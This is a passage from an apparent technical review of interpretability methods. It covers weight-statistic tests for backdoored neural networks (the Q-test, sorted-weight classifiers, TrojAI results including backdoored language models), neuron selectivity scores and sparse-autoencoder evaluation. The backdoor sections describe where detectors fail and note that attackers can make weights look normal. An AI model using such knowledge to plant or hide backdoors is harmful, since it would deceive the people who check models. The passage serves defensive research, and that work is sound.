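Suppose a network has eight classes, and the largest average is 0.014, the second largest 0.002 and the smallest −0.010. Then Q is 0.012/0.024 = 0.5, which is above 0.468, the threshold for an outlier at 90% confidence with eight classes.

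The test was tried on 676 image classifiers of many designs, 174 of which had backdoors. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a threshold that flagged 9% of clean networks, the test missed 16% of backdoored ones according to the paper's results table, but 2% according to its text. On 60 traffic-sign classifiers with a single design, the test separated clean and backdoored networks perfectly.

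Even the better of these error rates would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors were rare. If one network in a thousand had a backdoor, and a test missed 2% of those networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, only 2.5% of the networks it flagged would have a backdoor.

The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The target row's average was higher than in a clean version of the same network, and the other rows' averages were lower, as the theory predicts. But the target row's average had started unusually low, so it still did not stand out. Detecting the change required the clean version, which someone checking a downloaded network would not normally have.

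Where the test works, it identifies the target class, which most weight statistics can't do. It can do so because the theory links a specific change in the network's behaviour to a specific row. The test doesn't identify the trigger. Fields and colleagues examined two face-recognition networks with the same target class, one triggered by a small square and the other by a watermark, and the two networks' plots of row averages looked almost identical.

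### Classifying sorted weights

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for a linear boundary between the weights of networks labelled clean and those labelled backdoored, all with the same architecture. They did not start from a theory of what a backdoor does to the weights. They usually scaled each array of weights to the same standard deviation, chose the 25 arrays that best separated the two groups, and then chose the 1,000 individual weights within those arrays that best separated them. A logistic regression on these weights gave the probability that a new network had a backdoor.

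This requires a given position to mean the same thing in every network, and often it doesn't. If two hidden neurons in a layer swap places and take all their connections with them, the network computes the same function. In networks that start from different random weights, similar neurons will end up in different places, so comparing the weights position by position mostly compares noise.

Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the weights of each array from smallest to largest, so the first entry is always the minimum, the middle one the median, and the last one the maximum. The sorted list is a very detailed set of quantiles, and reordering the hidden neurons does not change it.

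However, sorting removes much more than the order of the neurons. Reordering the neurons on either side of a 100 × 100 matrix between two hidden layers can produce about 10³¹⁶ versions of the matrix, all equivalent once the neighbouring layers are adjusted to match. Its 10,000 entries can be arranged in about 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹ ways, and sorting gives the same result for all of them. It keeps only the histogram of each array and discards which weights belong to the same neuron, so a classifier of sorted weights uses only marginal information.

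That information was often enough to detect backdoors. Huster and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). On image classifiers trained from random starting weights for a 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. For CIFAR-100, the AUC was 1.0 with or without sorting.

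Sorting was less useful for networks fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network, because their neurons tend to keep their positions, and those positions carry information. For three such groups of image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.94, from 1.0 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81. Sorted versions still reached 0.99 on the competition leaderboard for the same task.

The researchers also trained 400 Fashion-MNIST classifiers with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark. A detector trained on only one kind and tested on the other scored between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorted weights, and between 0.45 and 0.63 with unsorted weights. The sorted weights must therefore contain some trace that both kinds of backdoor share. This makes the detector more useful, but it also means that its score depends little on what the trigger looks like.

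Nobody has a good account of what this trace is. Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, which might be expected because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In a set of ResNets, the average size of the weight arrays overlapped so much between backdoored and clean networks that it distinguished them no better than chance. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, still identified 64% of networks correctly when it received the size of each array separately.

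### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, the organisers gave teams clean and backdoored networks to learn from, then tested their detectors on unseen networks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches: weight analysis, which uses only the parameters, and trigger inversion, which runs the network many times to search for an input that sets off the backdoor.

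The table compares AUC scores from the later rounds. The "statistics" column shows a method from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which feeds means, extremes, kurtosis, norms and singular values to a standard classifier. The singular values give it some spectral information. The "sorted" column shows the version of Huster and colleagues' method that sorts the weights and uses no pretrained network for comparison, so it is purely marginal. The "unsorted" column shows their standard version, which subtracts the pretrained weights first. A dash means the method's table of results doesn't include the round.

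| Round and task | Statistics | Linear, unsorted | Linear, sorted | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 12: malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 13: object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
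| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | – |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware in Android apps | 0.99 | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18: malicious network traffic | 0.72 | – | – | 0.71 |
| 19: large language models | – | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in most of these rounds, and in round 11 it clearly beat trigger inversion. The purely marginal version usually did only slightly worse than the unsorted one. In round 13, however, the linear classifiers fell to chance, while trigger inversion reached 0.93. The networks in that round used several datasets and architectures, and the test networks came from a different distribution than the training networks, with different triggers.

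A high AUC doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities either. In round 18, the ICSI method's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97. Answering "50%" for every network would have scored 0.69, which is better.

The choice of summary made a large difference. In round 12, a team from SRI International used histograms of weights and eigenvalues with 100 bins each, and a classifier that ignored which layer each histogram came from. This method scored 0.67, while the ICSI method scored 0.99. When the SRI team replaced the histograms with the raw weights and used a classifier insensitive to the order of neurons, the score rose to 0.80. So the histograms seem to have lost some information about the backdoors that was in the arrangement of the weights. But much of the shortfall probably came from ignoring the layers, which Reese and colleagues suggest was a weakness of the design.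 Pooling the layers also made accuracy predictions worse.

With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the ICSI method's accuracy fell as the networks grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs bigger changes, which stand out more. The ICSI team warns that other factors may contribute, since a larger network also produces more statistics, so a classifier needs more example networks to avoid overfitting.

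For language, the results depend heavily on the kind of model. Weight analysis worked well on the small question-answering models of round 15. Round 9 covered three language tasks with three architectures each, so Huster and colleagues had only about 23 example networks per combination. Their method generally needs about 50. After they added more networks, the average AUC was 0.77.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. In round 19, which used seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, two of the methods with perfect scores relied on the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text, not on its weights. When the organisers tested the four best detectors on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably, in the worst case a detector fell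 to roughly the level of guessing.

### Why detection depends on a reference population

A detector can separate two groups of networks without representing anything they have learned. For example, a classifier of sorted weights would give a backdoored network the same score after a shuffle that destroyed the backdoor. Its success shows that, among networks trained in a certain way, those with backdoors tend to have slightly different weight histograms, but not which input triggers the backdoor or which neurons implement it. Reese and colleagues note that this is a practical drawback, because trigger inversion can produce the trigger as evidence, while weight analysis produces only a probability.

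Many harmless choices also change the weight histogram. Within a TrojAI round, the organisers controlled how they made the clean and backdoored networks, so a classifier could learn the differences that remained. Someone with a single downloaded network has no similarly made networks to compare it with. An odd histogram could come from a backdoor, an unusual learning rate, or compression after training. The organisers tested various kinds of detectors and found that many were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

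A backdoor detection method that needs no examples of backdoored networks still needs examples of clean ones. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) fine-tuned 30 clean and 22 backdoored copies of the same face-recognition network. They fitted a statistical model to the final linear layer of 18 clean copies and used it to measure how unusual that layer was in each of the others. The scores perfectly separated the remaining 12 clean copies from all 22 backdoored ones.

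This method treats all the weights of a neuron as one vector, so it is not marginal. Its model fitted best with one cluster per vector, whether it described the layer as 1,792 vectors or as 512. Each vector therefore ended up in nearly the same place in every clean copy, which let the researchers describe normal weights precisely. They could do this only because they had the clean training data and the same pretrained starting point.

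The Q-test of Fields and colleagues comes closest to not needing a reference population, since it compares the classes of one network with each other. But the researchers chose their reported thresholds using hundreds of networks they knew to be clean or backdoored, and the test can mislead when the classes already differ, as in the age-estimation network. An attacker can also deliberately make the weight distributions look normal, so a normal result from any of these tests does not prove that a network is clean.

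## Selectivity scores and top examples for single neurons

Weight statistics that predict accuracy or flag a backdoor don't show what any particular neuron responds to. To find out, researchers usually score how strongly a neuron prefers one class of input, or look at the inputs that activate it most. Both methods reveal more than a histogram does, but they examine neurons one at a time.

### The class selectivity index

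Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activation over the images of each class, took the highest class average, μ_max, and compared it with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

For activations after a ReLU, the index ranges from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A neuron that averages 3.0 on its preferred class and 0.5 on the rest scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. In convolutional networks, "neuron" here means a whole filter, with its output averaged over all image positions.

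As Morcos and colleagues note, a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and every image of a class produces the same activation:

| Response to the ten classes | Selectivity | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for one class, 0 for the others | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 for five classes, 0 for the others | 0.38 | 1 bit |
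| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 bits |

The last neuron identifies the class every time but has the lowest score. The index also doesn't measure how reliably a neuron responds, so a neuron that fires for 5% of the images of one class, and for nothing else, gets the maximum score of 1.

Selectivity and information can move in opposite directions in trained networks too. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, lowered neurons' selectivity but raised the information they carried about the class.

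### Removing neurons singly and in groups

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend more on their selective neurons by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring the effect on test loss. In a small network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information gave similar results, so the index's low scores for graded responses don't explain the finding.

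However, overall loss can hide damage to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed a neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the same layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

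At this level, removing a more selective neuron did tend to cause a larger loss in the class most affected. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that this was not always the neuron's preferred class. Classes also depended on more than one neuron. When the five neurons that mattered most to a class were removed, the class lost about 28 points on average, and when ten were removed, it lost more than 40.

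Redundancy also makes single removals hard to interpret. If two neurons carry the same signal, removing either may change nothing, even though removing both can do serious damage. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites a result from *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) that removing a pair of neurons often did more damage than the two separate removals added together.

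Amjad and colleagues therefore removed neurons cumulatively, in order of their scores. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones, in line with the earlier result. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the more informative neurons generally did more damage. This is Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups reverses once the groups are pooled. Neurons in the first layer individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer depends on them. Many neurons in the second layer duplicate one another, even though they individually carry more information. The layer-by-layer pattern was clear in networks with ReLU activations and weaker with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation.

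One layer of their CIFAR-10 network had many redundant neurons. They had to remove about 250 of its highest-scoring neurons to stop the network from classifying, yet 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. Neurons can also be necessary despite having zero selectivity, as when two on/off neurons determine the class by a parity rule and losing either would destroy the information.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

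Removing a neuron from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place, because training adjusted all the other neurons to its presence. Leavitt and Morcos instead controlled selectivity during training, by adding the average index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. These are the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection:

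| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant change from α = 0 |
| +5 | above 0.35 | about 25% |

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 lost no accuracy when a penalty on class selectivity cut its selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 points when the cut was a factor of 20, to nearly zero. These networks could therefore classify well with almost no class-selective neurons. Forcing their neurons to be more selective lowered accuracy.

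The penalty might only move selective responses from single neurons to combinations of neurons, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the linear combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the maximum hardly changed, so scores for individual neurons would understate how selective those layers still were.

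Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why ordinary training produces so many selective neurons if networks can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they tracked ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell again in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers (α = −20) harmed the network when applied from the start, but barely changed final accuracy when it began after the first pass or later.

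Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons help the network early in training, perhaps as crude shortcuts to the answer, and that those in the finished network are partly left over from that phase. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate selectivity as the cause. A penalty of α = −1 from the start made little difference. Only stronger penalties did harm, and they might have disrupted early learning in other ways. Rewarding selectivity in the first few passes did not help.

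### Top examples and the examples they leave out

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly covers only the extreme end of the neuron's distribution, though it seems more informative than a score because the reader can see what the inputs have in common. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested several selectivity measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

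One neuron was a poor detector of monarch butterflies, even though its selectivity index for them was 0.92 and 59 of its top 60 images showed them. Those 59 were under 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the collection, and 72 monarch images didn't activate the neuron at all. Lowering the activation threshold included more monarchs but added far more images of other things. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, about 99% of the images above it showed something other than a monarch.

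That last figure looks bad partly because only one image in 580 was a monarch, which inflates the share of false alarms, as in tests for rare backdoors. The rarity of monarchs doesn't explain the misses, though. Gale and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. High index values were also too common to mean much. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons analysed scored above 0.9.

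### An interpretability illusion in BERT

Top examples also depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through Google's language model BERT. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded BERT's 768 final-layer activations for a special marker token. These activations are commonly used as a summary of the sentence.

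Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of song lyrics. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. A researcher who had only one of these corpora would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron, but the three explanations have little in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per annotated neuron.

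They also tested how easily people find patterns. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

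The random sentences show that the annotators were not inventing all the patterns, although at least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences. The more important control is the random directions, whose top examples looked as meaningful as those of neurons. A coherent list of top examples is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that particular axis, though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

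The geometry of BERT's activations mostly explains why a neuron's top examples share a theme that changes from corpus to corpus. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to come from a cluster of related sentences. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each one. Some directions do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron–word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four corpora. If the groups were in random order, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million.

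The neurons in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output, not of an MLP layer just after an elementwise nonlinearity, so features are less likely to align with them. This makes it less surprising that they score the same as random directions. The study is strong evidence against trusting top examples from one corpus, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons are no more meaningful than random directions.

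### Shared words and shared meanings

A list of top examples can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. If a neuron fires for both "river bank" and "investment bank", standard measures count it as polysemantic, and researchers often take this as a sign of superposition. But the neuron may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these possibilities by comparing MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They summarized the result as

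R = (overlap for same word, different meaning − overlap for different word, same meaning) / (overlap for both the same − overlap for both different).

A positive R means sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It was positive in every layer of all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

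Some of this is expected, because a word enters the network as the same vector whatever its meaning, and context can change the activations only after that. For GPT-2, R was already 0.71 when computed from those input vectors alone. The first layer barely raised it, and later layers reduced it. This pattern fits a network that starts with word identity and gradually adds meaning, but never fully removes the word's influence.

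Ait Hou and Hwa selected neurons that fired reliably for a particular word, without using information about its senses. In GPT-2, 67% of these neurons responded almost equally to both senses, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. Among inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form.

That percentage doesn't show that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word identity, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer, and 10.4% on average across layers, lost the label. They describe the correction as conservative because it covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The confound is serious for tests built on ambiguous words, but many neurons may still combine unrelated features.

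### Neurons that recur across models

The case for single-neuron summaries is strongest for neurons that appear in several independently trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They computed the correlation between every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison after randomly rotating each layer of the second model, which shows how well neurons would match if the neuron axes were not special.

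In a medium-sized GPT-2, the best matches for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons during training and found that they appeared early. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and removing them significantly increased the model's loss.

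Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to different families of models, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation, and called these "Rosetta Neurons". The number of matches grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Those exponents imply that over this fiftyfold increase, the number of Rosetta Neurons grows 7 to 15 times, while their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

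Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a competition between features for a limited number of neurons. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature r be proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let sᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network then maximises

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. In the solution, sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The total isolation used grows as r₀^β, so the cutoff grows only as N^(1/β). Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The model also predicts that features already above the cutoff become cleaner as the network grows, while the remaining neurons stay mixed.

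To score a language-model neuron's selectivity, the researchers compared its output weights with the direction for each word in the vocabulary and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. A high value means that the neuron strongly affects only a few words. The average rose with model size for neurons that recur across models and stayed near zero for the others. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since a neuron dominated by one common feature is easier to match between models, but that doesn't obviously explain why the gap widens with scale.

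One neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters also passed the kind of test that the butterfly neuron failed. Dravid and colleagues identified it as a JavaScript neuron on general text, then used its activations to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, which requires few misses and few false alarms. A neuron that also fired on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This is a single chosen example, but it shows that one neuron's activation can be an accurate summary of a feature, even on a new corpus.

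### Telling the two kinds of neuron apart in advance

Some differences between these neurons are visible without reading their top examples. In the GPT-2 comparison, Gurnee and colleagues measured each neuron's input to its nonlinearity. For universal neurons, this input was usually negative and occasionally very positive, giving a strongly skewed distribution with very heavy tails. These neurons also tended to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they fired rarely. The other neurons' inputs typically had skewness and excess kurtosis near zero, like a Gaussian, which a mixture of many weak signals would produce.

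In this case, ordinary marginal statistics can help decide which neurons are worth describing individually. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with others in its own layer, which avoids the distortion that Amjad and colleagues found when pooling layers. But the statistics aren't enough on their own, since both neurons in the pentagon had heavy tails even though each mixed several features.

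Universal neurons are also rare, at about 1.3% of the total, so a kurtosis threshold that kept 90% of them and only 5% of the others would select about four other neurons for every universal one. Checking for a counterpart in an independently trained model is a more direct test, but it requires a second model of similar quality and can miss a clean feature that only one model has learned.

Neurons that fail these checks may still have top examples that look coherent, as BERT's random directions did. An explanation of such a neuron counts as evidence about it only if the explanation also holds on a different corpus and fits better than explanations of random directions in the same layer.

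## Scores for single latents of sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly describe the latents of a sparse autoencoder one at a time, as they did with neurons. They usually report a latent's firing rate, the text passages that activate it most strongly, and a score for how well a short description predicts when it fires.

Much of the evidence for the method consists of striking examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. One latent fired on both references to the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and changing a latent's value could change the model's output in the way the latent's description suggested.

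In "Scaling Monosemanticity", Templeton et al. checked that a latent fired only where its concept was present by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate activating passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They deliberately chose latents that were easy to interpret, and they acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to test whether latents capture the model's computations. The ratings cover only text on which the latent fires, so they can't reveal passages where the concept is present but the latent doesn't fire.

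### Firing rates and dead latents

A dead latent never fires. In the three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, with the largest share in the largest dictionary. A latent's firing rate can also depend on the layer's average activation, so it may not match the frequency of a concept.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The difference was already visible before training. If w is a latent's initial encoder weights, x the activation vector and μ its average over all inputs, the latent receives

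w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The term w·μ is the same for every input. If some coordinates have large, nearly constant values, this term dominates, and the latent fires on every input or on none, depending on the sign of w·μ.

Let γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. Simon and colleagues derived that the share of dead latents, those that never receive a positive input, is about Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the observed share of dead latents was 0.82.

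γ is a marginal statistic because it uses only the means and standard deviations of single coordinates, and it is a useful predictor here. Subtracting the mean before training reduced the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. A latent may therefore be dead because of outlying coordinates rather than because it represents a rare concept.

### How an explanation score is computed

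An automatic explanation score requires two steps. A language model reads a latent's top examples and writes a description, such as "economic development". A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other text. The early work on GPT-2's neurons predicted the activation at every token and correlated the predictions with the real values, which is expensive. Two cheaper tests have become common:

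- In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent fires.
- In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked with special characters, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are ones on which the latent fires.

Fuzzing therefore also tests whether the description identifies the right words within a passage. Researchers report accuracy or the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

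A description can score well without being precise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a detection test with 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 1,000, and its description fits 90% of those passages and 10% of all others. The expected accuracy on this test is 90%, but in ordinary text fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the description would activate the latent.

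Both tests use only the text and one latent's activations, so they don't measure whether the network uses the latent or how the other latents activate at the same time.

### Autoencoders trained on randomised transformers

If explanation scores measure what a network has learned, they should fall when the learning is removed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They resampled every weight matrix from a Gaussian with the matrix's original mean and variance. Like the weight shuffles described earlier, this preserves summary statistics of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The resulting models had very poor language-modelling loss, with or without an autoencoder in place.

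They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Randomised | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the trained vectors for tokens at the input and output |
| Initial checkpoint | The weights before any training |
| Control | The trained weights, but with a new random input vector each time a token occurs |

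Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer has coordinates, with 32 active at a time. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate explanations of 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder.

In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the two versions. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models tested this way. Explanation scores also depended little on the autoencoder's quality. In a one-billion-parameter model, an autoencoder with only twice as many latents as coordinates, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar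 scores.

Randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low scores. The gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as models grew, although Heap and colleagues describe the two as similar overall even at 70M. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers had found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A random network can produce explainable latents because it still receives the same vector every time a word such as "papers" occurs. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse list, so an autoencoder can still find it. This argument covers only linear steps. In simulations, small random networks with a ReLU also made their inputs easier to describe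 sparsely, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

### Entropy over tokens

Another statistic did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share pₜ of its total activation in the top examples that fell on each distinct token t, and then the entropy of these shares:

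H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, so the randomised models' latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

Entropy alone isn't enough, because it was also high in the control, whose latents fired on many tokens for no apparent reason. But when the researchers plotted entropy against the fuzzing score for each latent in the largest model, only the trained version had latents that scored high on both. In the randomised versions, latents that fired on more kinds of token had worse explanations. Both numbers describe a single latent, so in this case per-latent summaries contained the information, and averaging the scores had hidden it.

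Defenders of sparse autoencoders had suggested much the same explanation in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which followed an early version of the paper. Several replies blamed the evaluation method. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, since "fires on this token" is a complete description, and that all three examples shown from random models were of this kind. It gave a latent that tracks position in the text as an example of something a random transformer would not produce. It also quoted Anthropic's account of its 2023 experiment, in which the researchers could make little sense of a random model's latents except those that responded to single tokens.

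These replies are persuasive about the autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues agree that autoencoders can capture more from trained models than from random ones. But the replies also concede that a high average score can come entirely from latents that respond to individual tokens.

### Recovering known features

Comparisons with the randomised transformers test whether a score depends on what the network learned. Synthetic data allow a more direct test because the researchers know the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent.

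| Autoencoder design | Equally common features: variance explained | Recovered | Unequal frequencies: variance explained | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | – | 99.9% | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none | about 71% | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule leaves it less room to find alternative solutions. TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to identify the directions. The other designs explained two thirds of the variance with mostly wrong directions, and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

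When the features had unequal frequencies, they ranged from about three activations per million inputs to about 6% of inputs, and the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Variance explained is a poor measure of how many features were recovered because common features dominate it. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and still reconstruct its input well. This matters if a feature of interest, such as one for a rare kind of deception, is seldom active.

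The features in this experiment were independent, unlike those of a real network. On a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, TopK again recovered directions best. On a real language model, however, TopK did not clearly outperform versions of itself with random parts.

### Autoencoders with random parts

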